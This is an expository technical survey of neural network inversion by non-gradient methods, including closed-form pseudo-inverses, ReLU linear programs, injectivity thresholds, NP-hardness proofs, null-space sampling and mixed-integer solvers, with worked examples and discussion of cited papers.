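# Recovering a neural network's inputs without gradient descent

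## What inversion asks, and what gradient descent leaves unanswered

Neural network inversion is the task of finding an input that makes a trained neural network produce a given result. A network normally turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. In inversion, someone has the output, or a vector of numbers from inside the network, and wants to know what the input was. Researchers use inversion mainly to learn what information a network keeps about its inputs. It also matters in practice, because a company that stores such vectors may be storing its users' text without realising it.

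The usual method, gradient descent, starts with a trial input, measures how far the result is from the target, and adjusts the input to shrink the gap. The idea is forty years old and works on almost any network, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Other methods can answer some of them: algebra on the weights, constraint solvers, evolutionary search, testing candidate tokens one by one, and second networks trained to run the mapping backwards.

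### Preimages and collisions

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the network is a function f that maps an input x to an output y = f(x). The preimage of y is the set of all inputs that f maps to y. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision, and a function without collisions is injective. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, call inversion an ill-posed problem because the mapping from outputs back to inputs is usually one-to-many. They note that, in general, infinitely many inputs produce a given output.

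Both the weight matrix and the activation function can cause collisions, as a very small network shows. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix (a table of learned numbers), adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) has two inputs and one output. The preimage of 5 is the whole line x₁ + x₂ = 5, because adding an amount to x₁ and subtracting it from x₂ doesn't change the sum. Such changes move the input along the direction (1, −1), which spans the null space of the weight matrix. The preimage of 0 is larger. It contains every point with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, because ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero.

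If the only allowed inputs are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4), the outputs are 1, 2 and 7. These are all different, so the same function is injective on this set. Whether a network is injective therefore depends on which inputs are allowed. An image classifier maps well over 100,000 pixel values, each free to vary, to perhaps 1,000 scores, so some different images must produce the same scores. A language model takes sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and whether it is injective is much less obvious.

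### What a language model computes on the way

Before a language model processes a sentence such as "The cat sat down", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many inversion studies, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector in a table, and the model's layers transform these vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A last weight matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

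GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, so its hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. In "The cat sat", the state at "cat" would be the same if the next word were "slept", while the state at "sat" depends on all three words.

An encoder network instead condenses a whole text or image into a single vector, an embedding, which a search system can store and compare with others. Hidden states, logits and embeddings can each be the target of an inversion, but some provide more to work with than others. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) starts from one last-layer vector for every token of the text, while someone who has intercepted an embedding has one vector for the whole text.

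### Descent on the input

The gradient method looks for the input x that minimises

E(x) = ‖f(x) − y‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the trial result and the target. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the input looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The gradient of E points in the direction in which E rises fastest, so the method takes a small step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Back-propagation computes the gradients, as it does in training, but inversion uses them to change the input instead of the weights.

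Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, introduced this swap with a toy text-to-speech network. Its input was a window of three letters and its output was the sound of the middle one. Williams trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won). He then froze the weights, presented sounds one at a time, and adjusted the letters over about 50 rounds to find a spelling. "Was" and "won" begin with the same two sounds. After those two, the leading spelling was "wos", which was not in the training set. The final consonant then determined whether the vowel became "a" or "o". Williams recognized that the problem is underdetermined in general, and suggested looking for the solution nearest to a given starting point.

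Linden and Kindermann (1989) developed the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets* and proposed using it to examine networks and test their reliability. *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a Usenet post with a short history of the field, describes one use, in which inversion easily produces counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes, a person labels them correctly, and further training on them moves the boundary.

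The penalty term became important when researchers inverted image networks. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. They started from random noise and used two penalties, one to keep pixel values within a normal range and one to discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the image, and that the reconstructions differ more from one another the deeper the layer.

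Mahendran and Vedaldi needed the penalties because a preimage contains many inputs that nobody would recognise as a picture. Earlier work had shown that structured noise could make any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed image description. They reconcile this with their own faithful reconstructions by noting that such noise rarely occurs in natural images. That seems right, but it also means that part of a reconstruction comes from the penalty. The penalty is an example of a prior, which is an assumption about likely inputs made before the target is known.

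### Where descent falls short

The two-input layer from above shows most of the difficulties. With a target of 5 and no penalty, descent from (1, 0) ends at (3, 2), and descent from (0, 1) ends at (2, 3). Both answers are exact, and which one descent reaches depends only on the starting point. Descent from (−1, −1) never moves because the sum is negative and ReLU returns zero. A small change to either input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero.

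Results from larger networks also depend on the starting point. Lu and colleagues call them "random inversions" because the user has little control over which one the method returns. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this dependence to generate different reconstructions by restarting from different noise. They print five visibly different reconstructions from one 1,000-number code, all practically equivalent to the network. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran the search from three starting points and found that all three results matched the target about equally well, but none aligned closely with the image that had produced the target.

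A penalty makes the choice of preimage less arbitrary, but descent then usually misses an exact preimage. With 0.1 × (x₁² + x₂²) added to the toy problem, descent from either of the two good starting points ends at about (2.38, 2.38), where the output is 4.76 instead of 5. The distance term is already flat at an exact preimage, so the penalty pulls the trial input away unless the penalty is flat there too. Lu and colleagues raised this problem with a version of the method that penalised distance from a chosen reference input. On a network with six inputs, that version had not converged after 10,000 iterations, even with a small penalty.

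When gradient descent stalls, the user cannot tell whether no input gives the target or whether the search missed it. With several non-linear layers, the objective is generally not convex, so descent may settle in a local minimum well above the lowest value. Finding one input with f(x) = y proves that the preimage of y is not empty, but it is no evidence that the preimage contains only that input. Any claim that only one input could have produced a given vector therefore has to be established by some method other than descent.

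Gradient descent also needs derivatives. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this the only requirement of their algorithm, but to meet it for the hand-designed descriptions SIFT and HOG, they first had to rebuild both as convolutional networks. Someone who sees only a commercial chatbot's written replies can't compute the derivatives.

Text is difficult for gradient descent because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Słowikowski and Majewski address this by replacing the unknown token with a vector that can take any value. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the hidden state it produces matches the target. The program then tries the real tokens with the nearest vectors, one at a time, and keeps the first that reproduces the target hidden state. On ten-token snippets of web text and the smallest GPT-2, this method recovered 66.9% of the snippets without error when allowed 1,000 steps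 and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

The two authors credit the longer candidate list for the improvement. Their own figures suggest that the list explains only part of the gain, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list already gave about 84%. The longer list's 10,000 candidates are also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a fair share of the search is trial and error. The mistakes fall mostly on "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose vectors are so close to their neighbours' that a tiny remaining error leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms are recovered almost without error, which is a privacy risk.

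Other gradient methods do far worse on the same kind of task. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, tested HardPrompts on 20-token prompts. It recovered none of them, after an average of more than an hour and a half. HardPrompts uses gradients to find prompts that work, not to recover the original wording, so the test is harsh, but the result shows how different those two aims are.

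### What counts as non-gradient

Here, an inversion method counts as non-gradient if, given a target, it recovers the input without running gradient descent on that input. The method may still use derivatives elsewhere, as many do, and almost every network is trained by gradient descent. Three kinds of method are borderline under this definition.

Trained inverters count as non-gradient methods. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes the classical method, from Dosovitskiy and Brox, which trains a separate network for each layer of interest to turn that layer's vectors back into images, minimizing the average squared error. Training uses gradients to set the inverter's weights, but the trained inverter then computes an image directly from a new vector, without adjusting a trial input.

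Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their gradient descent method with HOGgle, a method trained in advance to invert HOG. HOGgle took two to three seconds per image, while gradient descent took sixty, but HOGgle's average error was 66%, compared with 28% for gradient descent. The comparison somewhat favours gradient descent, because the error is the distance between HOG vectors, which is the quantity gradient descent minimises.

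Root-finding with a Jacobian belongs with gradient descent because it also uses derivatives to move a trial input towards a smaller squared error. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to vision transformers through the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which solves (JᵀJ + μI)δ = Jᵀ(y − f(x)) for a step δ, adds δ to the trial input x, and repeats. When μ is large, the step shrinks to an ordinary small gradient step. When μ is small, the step is larger and the method is often much faster, but the result still depends on the starting point.

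Token search is the subtlest case. SipIt, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, uses gradients to pick which tokens to try early, but accepts or rejects each one using a forward pass through the model. If it tried tokens in random order, it would recover the same text, only far more slowly. Because the gradients affect only the running time, SipIt counts as non-gradient. Słowikowski and Majewski's procedure also ends by trying tokens, but it counts as a gradient method because its list of candidates comes from gradient descent, and it fails if the right token is missing from that list.

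### Distinguishable, recoverable, used

People often say that a network "retains" information about its input, and the word covers three different claims.

The weakest requirement is that different inputs produce different hidden states. This property is called injectivity on a given set of inputs, and it can be proved. In practice, it also helps to know the margin, which is the smallest distance between the hidden states of different inputs in the set, because rounding or added noise can make two very close hidden states indistinguishable.

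A stronger claim is that somebody could recover the input with a practical amount of computation. Distinguishability does not imply this. GPT-2's vocabulary allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, and knowing that each has its own final hidden state does not help find the right one. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof covers the last hidden state alone, but their algorithm needs the states at all positions, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. Recovery can also succeed where distinguishability fails. If several inputs share a vector but only one of them is a plausible English sentence, a method with a good prior over text will choose that one and usually be right.

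The third claim is that the model uses the information. A hidden state might contain two numbers, both copied from the input, while the next layer uses the first and multiplies the second by zero. Anyone could then recover the second number perfectly, even though it has no effect on anything the network does. Shu makes the general point that being able to decode something from a representation does not establish that the model uses it. Finding out requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

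## Undoing a network layer by layer, and when that becomes hard

A trained network is a chain of simple steps. If each step can be undone, it is possible to work back from an output to an input without a trial input or a search. The algebra also describes the other inputs that produce the same output, which gradient descent does not. This works well for a single layer, but with two or more ReLU layers it can become as hard as the standard hard problems of computer science.

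### Inverse sigmoids and pseudo-inverses

Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, worked out the method for a network with one hidden layer. Its activation function was a bipolar sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The curve always rises, so each value in that range comes from exactly one number, and undoing it is easy. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and σ is the sigmoid, the network computes y = σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)), and Rossen's inverse is

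x̂ = W₁⁺ σ⁻¹(W₂⁺ σ⁻¹(y)).

W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. Unlike an ordinary inverse, it exists for every matrix. Multiplying a target y by W⁺ gives the shortest vector x among those that bring Wx as close as possible to y.

For W = [1 1] and a target of 3, the pseudo-inverse returns (1.5, 1.5). If the true input was (2, 1), the answer is off by (0.5, −0.5), which lies in the null space of W. The pseudo-inverse always sets the null-space component of the input to zero. No calculation on the output can recover that component, because it never affected the output.

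Rossen computes the pseudo-inverse with a singular value decomposition. This finds a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and a singular value for each pair, which is the factor by which W stretches a vector along the input direction. The pseudo-inverse divides by the non-zero singular values. Input directions with a singular value of zero span the null space, so the decomposition also gives a basis for it. For [1 1], the only non-zero singular value is √2, along (1, 1). Rossen suggested that if the computed input is physically impossible or too costly, the user can add whichever null-space vector improves it most.

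The null space of the first matrix matters most, because two inputs that differ by a vector in it give the same values in the first hidden layer and therefore in every later layer. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (2024) points out that this holds however far the input moves in such a direction, and uses it to hide information in images. Later layers can add more collisions between inputs, and Rossen notes that these need not form a linear space.

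The formula does not always return an input that reproduces y. Rossen considers it sufficient that the network has at least as many inputs as outputs and that the rank of W₁ (its number of non-zero singular values) is at least the rank of W₂. A small example shows that this is not quite enough. Suppose one input x feeds two hidden units, each with a weight of 1, and the output depends only on the first hidden unit. Both parts of the condition hold. In the real network the two hidden units always have the same value, but the pseudo-inverse of W₂ sets the second to zero. The next step averages the two values, so the formula returns x/2 instead of x. This can happen when a layer is wider than the one before it, because most vectors in the wider layer then don't correspond to any input.

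The sigmoid's limited range causes a separate problem. Suppose W₂ = [2 1 1] and all three hidden values are 0.9. The pseudo-inverse gives (1.2, 0.6, 0.6), but a sigmoid unit cannot output 1.2. Adding the null-space vector (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3) makes the values valid again, but the pseudo-inverse formula does not provide that vector.

Even where an exact inverse exists, it can be unstable. If a singular value is 0.01, the forward pass shrinks values along that direction by a factor of 100 and the inverse enlarges them by the same factor, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value is called the condition number, and a value near 1 means the inverse is stable. Rossen's rule of thumb is that when the singular values of W₂ differ by much more than a factor of ten, an output with a small random change often has no inverse, because the change pushes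 the hidden values out of the sigmoid's range.

Pattichis and Pattichis (2024), in *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis using Vector Spaces*, calculated the condition number for a one-layer network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. It was 7.22, comfortably within Rossen's limit. But a low condition number only means that whatever gets through the layer is easy to recover, and this network turns 784 pixels into ten scores, so its null space has at least 774 dimensions. For an average 8, the part of the image that the weights for "8" ignore has a dark eight in it, as it should if the weights have captured the digit. For most other digits, the ignored part still contains much of the digit, yet the network was 92% accurate.

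### One ReLU layer as a linear program

ReLU has no inverse, but its output still constrains the input. A positive output equals the sum that went into it. A zero shows only that the sum was zero or less. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative Models, One Layer at a Time*, wrote this down as a linear program. They wanted to invert generators, networks that turn a short vector of numbers into an image. For a layer with weight rows wᵢ, biases bᵢ and output y, they look for an x with

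wᵢ·x + bᵢ = yᵢ wherever yᵢ > 0,

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0 wherever yᵢ = 0.

Software can solve such a system in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The solutions are exactly the preimage of y. They form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution.

A ReLU layer with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and no biases can be inverted exactly for some inputs but not others. The input (2, −1) gives the sums 2, −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into the output (2, 0, 1). The two positive outputs require x₁ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, so x₂ = −1 and the recovery is exact. The input (2, −3) gives the sums 2, −3 and −1, which ReLU turns into (2, 0, 0). The single positive output gives only one equation, x₁ = 2. The zeros require x₂ ≤ 0 and 2 + x₂ ≤ 0, so x₂ could be any value of −2 or less.

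In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues turned this into a test for individual inputs. If the rows with positive outputs include as many linearly independent rows as there are inputs, the preimage is a single point. Otherwise it is almost always an infinite set, either bounded or unbounded. They trained an MNIST network with 3,500 units in its first layer and sorted the test images this way. Images with at least 784 positive outputs, one for each pixel, should have a unique preimage. With fewer than about 723, the preimage was always unbounded. Between those two numbers, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded.

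The bounded preimages were of little practical interest, because the equations constrained the image so tightly that any change they allowed was imperceptible. A narrow layer can allow much larger changes. In a network with only 100 units in the first layer, Behrmann and colleagues altered a picture of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and then like a 4, without changing any of the 100 values, so every later layer gives identical results for all three pictures.

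### When a ReLU layer is injective

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition under which a ReLU layer without biases has no collisions. For every input x, the rows with wᵢ·x ≥ 0 must span the input space. The three-row layer fails at (2, −3) because only the row (1, 0) satisfies wᵢ·x ≥ 0 there, and one row cannot span a plane.

An injective layer therefore needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. Take an input x for which none of the sums wᵢ·x is zero. Each row gives a positive sum for exactly one of x and −x. With n inputs, x needs n positive rows and −x needs another n, so the layer needs at least 2n rows. That number is enough if the rows come in opposite pairs. With rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the input (2, −3) gives (2, 0, 0, 3), and subtracting the second half from the first returns (2, −3).

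Puthawala and colleagues also show that, for an injective ReLU layer, the distance between two outputs is at least C times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant C greater than zero. C depends on the smallest singular value, taken over all inputs, of W restricted to the rows that are active together. An injective layer can therefore have a C so small that rounding errors make recovery useless.

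Although the preimage of one given output is easy to find, it is hard to check that every output of a particular layer has just one preimage, because the number of different sets of active rows can grow exponentially. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper's algorithm takes time that grows roughly as (n + 1)ⁿ for n inputs, so it suits only layers with few inputs.

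Layers with random weights need far more than 2n outputs to be injective, because a single input direction that gives unusually few positive outputs is enough for a collision. Puthawala and colleagues studied weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. As the layer grows, a collision becomes almost certain with 3.3 or fewer outputs per input, and injectivity becomes almost certain with 10.5 or more. A geometric argument predicted a sharp threshold between these limits at 8.34, while *Injectivity of ReLU Networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) used statistical physics to predict one at about 6.7. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) offers a proof that the threshold exists and lies between 4 and 7, which rules out 8.34. Numerical estimates put it near 6.698, but the proof does not establish that value.

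These results cover all real-valued inputs, but networks in practice receive a much smaller set. Haider, Ehler and Balazs study inputs of limited length in *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023). In one of their examples, a layer takes two-dimensional inputs and has three weight rows of length 1, pointing 120° apart. If each row also has a bias of 0.5, no two inputs inside the unit circle give the same output, although the general rule requires four rows. A large enough positive bias keeps every unit active on a bounded set, so ReLU discards nothing. Non-negative inputs also help, and any layer that follows a ReLU layer receives only these. The width rules also don't determine whether two texts can share a hidden state, because a language model receives only token sequences.

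A network can also be injective even if one of its layers is not, because a layer only has to separate the vectors that reach it. Puthawala and colleagues show that doubling the dimension once, between the network's input and its output, can be enough, without doubling it at every layer.

### Why two layers can be hard

With two ReLU layers, the preimage of an output may no longer be convex. Lei and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, which apply ReLU to x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂. The output unit subtracts the second hidden value from the first and applies ReLU again. The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give 1, but their midpoint, (0, 2), gives 2, so the set of inputs that give 1 is not convex and no single linear program can describe it.

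Working backwards one layer at a time can also fail, because the linear program for the last layer may return any of infinitely many hidden vectors, possibly one that no input produces. If we knew which hidden units were zero, the whole problem would again be a linear program, but m hidden units allow up to 2ᵐ patterns of zero and non-zero.

Lei and colleagues proved that no shortcut works for every network unless P = NP. They did so by building a network whose inversion solves 3-SAT, a logic problem to which thousands of others reduce. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. The proof codes true as 1 and false as −1, and gives each clause one hidden unit. The weight is −1 for a plain variable and +1 for a negated one, and the bias is −2. The unit for the example clause computes

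max(0, −a + b − c − 2).

The clause fails only if a is false, b is true and c is false, and then the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum is −1 or lower and the unit outputs 0. The output layer adds the hidden units, so it counts the failed clauses. An input that makes the output zero is an assignment that satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

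The result also holds for real-valued inputs. Lei and colleagues add two layers that clip every input to the range from −1 to 1, and a second output that sums the absolute values of the clipped inputs. Requiring that sum to equal the number of inputs forces each clipped input to be exactly 1 or −1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This version needs four layers. Froese and colleagues later proved a related result, that checking whether a network's output always stays within an allowed set is coNP-hard even with two layers, real inputs and a single output.

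In most inversion tasks, someone computed the target from a real input, so a solution exists, but knowing this does not make the general problem easier. A program that could quickly find an input whenever one exists could also solve 3-SAT. One could run it on a formula for its allotted time and test any answer with a forward pass. If the answer fails or none arrives in that time, the formula has no solution.

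However, the proof only shows that inversion is hard in the worst case. It uses a network whose weights encode a logic formula, which nobody trains a network to do. The networks people use may be easy to invert, which is why researchers still give whole networks to satisfiability solvers.

### Random weights and trained weights

Lei and colleagues also describe networks that are easy to invert, assuming that every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution and that each layer has at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. For a given input, each output then has an even chance of being positive, so a layer with k inputs has at least 1.05k positive outputs on average. Any k of these provide k independent equations, which the method solves to recover the layer's input exactly before moving to the previous layer. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows, but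 it is significant for small layers. With k = 20 and 42 outputs, the binomial distribution gives only a 68% chance of at least 20 positive outputs.

Their proof relies on a lemma stating that such a layer is injective. Puthawala and colleagues point out that this claim is too strong, since a random layer with 2.1 outputs per input almost certainly has collisions, where different inputs give the same output. The argument does support recovery of an input chosen without regard to the weights, which is all the recovery result needs. But it gives no protection against someone who uses the weights to look for a collision.

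On random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, the method recovered every input of up to 109 numbers, with 200 trials at each input size, while gradient descent failed completely on inputs of 60 or more numbers. When the target contains noise, a modified linear program finds an approximate input, but the guaranteed bound on the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Trained networks break the assumption of random weights because their layers can have fewer positive outputs, which leaves fewer equations for recovering the input. Lei and colleagues tested a trained MNIST generator with 20 inputs, 60 hidden units and 784 output pixels. If half of its outputs were positive, as in a random layer, there would be 392 equations for the 60 hidden values. An image usually had only 70 to 100 non-zero pixels, so the researchers kept the hidden layer small. At that size the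 linear program recovered most inputs accurately, while gradient descent missed the best solution in almost every case. Behrmann and colleagues similarly chose 3,500 units for their first layer because that made about 784 positive outputs likely, or 22% of the units. So even when a trained layer has at least four times as many outputs as inputs, it may provide only just enough equations.

Classifiers violate the other assumption too, because their layers narrow. The larger MNIST network of Pattichis and Pattichis has layers of 256, 256, 128, 32 and 10 units. Its first layer provides at most 256 equations for 784 pixels, which leaves at least 528 dimensions of the image undetermined. Lei and colleagues' theorem was not meant for such networks, and a faster algorithm would not help, because the output is consistent with infinitely many inputs. A method needs a prior to pick out the original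 image. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture with a built-in non-linear counterpart of the pseudo-inverse, but this does not help with a network that is already trained.

### Sampling the null space

Even when algebra cannot identify the original input, it can still find other inputs that produce the same output. Pattichis and colleagues do this with the "backward pass", an updated form of Rossen's method. It requires activation functions that never give the same value for two different numbers. They use SELU, which scales positive numbers by a constant and maps negative ones to between about −1.76 and 0. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.1, would also work. These functions remove the collisions caused by ReLU but not the instability, since undoing a leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.1 multiplies errors in negative values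 by ten at each layer.

The user chooses a target, such as a 90% probability for the digit 7. The program turns the probabilities back into logits by taking logarithms and subtracting their average. For each layer, starting from the last, it undoes the activation function, subtracts the bias and multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix. If the matrix's condition number is above a chosen limit, such as 100, the program first sets the smallest singular values to zero. It also adds a random vector from the layer's null space, so that each run gives a different result. Finally, it runs the image through the network to check that the output matches the target.

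Pattichis and colleagues ran the backward pass on fully connected MNIST networks with one, two and six layers, with accuracies of 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9%. They also inverted two vision transformers fine-tuned on the same digits, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base. For these they used Levenberg–Marquardt root-finding, starting from random images and running at most 30 iterations. All the generated images they show score at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for every other. The images from the one-layer network look slightly like digits, while those from the deeper networks and the transformers look like noise.

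A forward pass on each image confirms that these networks confidently classify noise as digits, but the explanation is less certain. Pattichis and colleagues report that the images look more random as networks become more complex, and they link this to the greater variance of complex models. But the backward pass adds noise at each layer that has a null space, so a deeper network can receive more of it. The transformer images began as noise, and nothing in root-finding required removing noise that did not affect the score. A fair comparison would keep the total noise the same across networks, but Pattichis and colleagues do not report one.

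They also claim that the backward pass generates all possible images with the given class probabilities, but setting small singular values to zero excludes some correct inputs. For example, if a layer multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 0.001, its condition number is 1,000, and only the input (1, 2) gives the output (1, 0.002). With a limit of 100, the program drops the small singular value and returns (1, 0). The null space is empty, so the random step adds nothing, and the program can never return the correct input.

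The conversion from probabilities to logits excludes further inputs. Adding the same number to all ten logits does not change the probabilities, so many logit vectors fit the target. The program uses only the one whose entries average zero, so it cannot find images that produce any of the others, however many samples the user draws.

Sampling is incomplete even within the part of the preimage that the program can reach. In a null space of several hundred dimensions, vectors with independent random coefficients nearly all have about the same length, so the samples lie in a thin shell around the pseudo-inverse solution. An image that looks like a digit would practically never turn up by chance. The noisy appearance of the samples is therefore no evidence that most of the preimage looks like noise, let alone that the network ignores the shapes of digits. The backward pass can show that a preimage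 contains strange inputs, but showing that it contains no input of some kind requires a method that accounts for every case.

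## Finding inputs with constraint solvers and evolutionary search

To cover every possible input, a user can write the network as a set of constraints. Each layer becomes a group of equations and inequalities, the target output becomes another constraint, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies them all. Some solvers are complete, meaning that given enough time they either find such an input or prove that none exists. No solver will be fast on every network, since inversion can encode 3-SAT.

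Evolutionary search provides no proof, but it needs much less access to the network. It runs a collection of trial inputs through the network, keeps those whose outputs are closest to the target, and varies them to make new ones. It doesn't use the weights, so it also works on a network that can only be queried through a web service. If the search fails, the right input may still exist among those it never tried.

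### Finding the edges of a preimage

Lu and colleagues turned inversion into a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise p(x) subject to f(x) = y and a ≤ x ≤ b.

The vectors a and b set the range of allowed inputs. Every solution has to match the target, whereas in the gradient method matching the target competes with the penalty. Here p only determines which of the matching inputs the solver returns. With p(x) = xᵢ, it returns the matching input with the smallest value of element i, and with p(x) = −xᵢ, the one with the largest. If p is the distance to a chosen reference point, it returns the nearest matching input.

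Finding the smallest and largest value of every input element gives a box that contains the whole preimage. Suppose the layer is again max(0, x₁ + x₂), with a target of 5 and both inputs limited to between 0 and 4. The smallest possible x₁ is 1, because x₂ cannot exceed 4, and the largest is 4. The same limits apply to x₂, so the box is the square from (1, 1) to (4, 4). The box is loose, since the preimage is only the diagonal from (1, 4) to (4, 1). But if the smallest and largest values are equal for every element, only one input gives the target.

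For networks with sigmoid units, Lu and colleagues approximated the sigmoid curve with straight segments between fixed points, 14 in most of their examples. This let them use a modified version of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs.

One example used Fisher's iris data, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A network with three hidden units, trained on 60 of the flowers, correctly classified every setosa, 93.3% of the versicolor and 96.7% of the virginica among the other 90. Lu and colleagues then took the network's outputs for 30 setosa test flowers and looked for the smallest and largest value of each measurement that would give the same output. All 240 resulting inputs had at least one measurement close to zero, so no such flower could exist, yet the network classified every one as setosa. The test flowers could not have revealed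 this, because they came from the same small region of the input space as the training flowers.

Lu and colleagues did the same with a network that read handwritten digits from 256-pixel images, but minimised or maximised the total darkness of chosen areas. The network accepted all 300 images, but none looked like a digit to a person. These inputs are extreme by design, so they show how far a preimage extends but not what a typical member looks like.

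Such inputs can also help repair a network. Lu and colleagues trained a network to learn which points in a plane lie inside a triangle. They started with 40 random points, then four times added 14 correctly labeled points from the boundary the network had learned and retrained it. The final boundary followed the triangle more closely than that of a network trained on 200 random points.

However, the boxes are not guaranteed to be exact. The constraint f(x) = y is non-linear, so the solver, like gradient descent, can stop at a local minimum. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim optimality. The straight segments also add error. For a target of 0.9 on a very small network, one returned input gave 0.909. Apart from that error, every input the solver returns belongs to the preimage, so the true box is at least as large as the computed one. Because it may be larger, an input might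 not be unique even if the computed smallest and largest values agreed.

### One binary variable per ReLU

ReLU networks need no such approximation, because ReLU already consists of two straight pieces. Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2021), in *Mixed Integer Neural Inverse Design*, encode each unit exactly, with a formulation that they took from research on verifying networks. Let s be the sum that enters a unit and h its output, and suppose that s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable z, which can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

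h ≥ s

h ≥ 0

h ≤ s − l(1 − z)

h ≤ uz

If z = 1, the inequality with l becomes h ≤ s, and since h ≥ s, h = s. If z = 0, the inequality with u becomes h ≤ 0, and since h ≥ 0, h = 0. In both cases h = max(0, s), and every constraint is linear. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is a mixed-integer linear program, and good commercial solvers exist for it.

A solver rarely has to try all 2ᵐ settings of the binary variables in a network with m such units. To minimise the distance between the output and a target, it first lets each binary variable z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Relaxing the problem only adds possibilities, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true one. The solver then creates two branches, one with a chosen z fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and solves the relaxed problem in each. If a branch's relaxed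 minimum is larger than the distance for an input already found, the solver discards that branch and all the settings in it. The gap is the difference between the smallest distance found so far and the lowest relaxed minimum among the remaining branches. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that no input comes closer to the target. If the smallest distance is still above zero, no input produces the target.

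How quickly this happens depends on the bounds l and u. If a unit's sum can run from −2 to 2, the relaxed problem allows an output as high as 1 when the sum is 0, although the real output is 0. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, it allows at most 0.25. If both bounds are on the same side of zero, the unit is always on or always off and needs no binary variable. Ansari and colleagues therefore compute bounds for every unit in advance, by minimising and maximising its sum with the same kind of program. They stop each run after at most 150 seconds and use the relaxed value, which never makes the bounds too narrow. Using the best value found so far could make them too narrow and exclude valid inputs.

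Their application was inverse design, which means finding the settings that give a desired result. In one test, a network with four hidden layers of 100 units predicted the colour spectrum of a mixture of four printing inks, and the solver searched for the mixture closest to each of 901 shades of grey. It found the optimum, with a gap of zero, for all 901, averaging a little over four minutes per shade. Gradient descent, restarted 50 times per shade, did almost as well, but this could be measured only by comparing its results with the solver's. With 44 inks and a smaller network of two 50-unit layers, the solver again found every optimum, taking 14 minutes per shade, while gradient descent gave poor mixtures for many shades.

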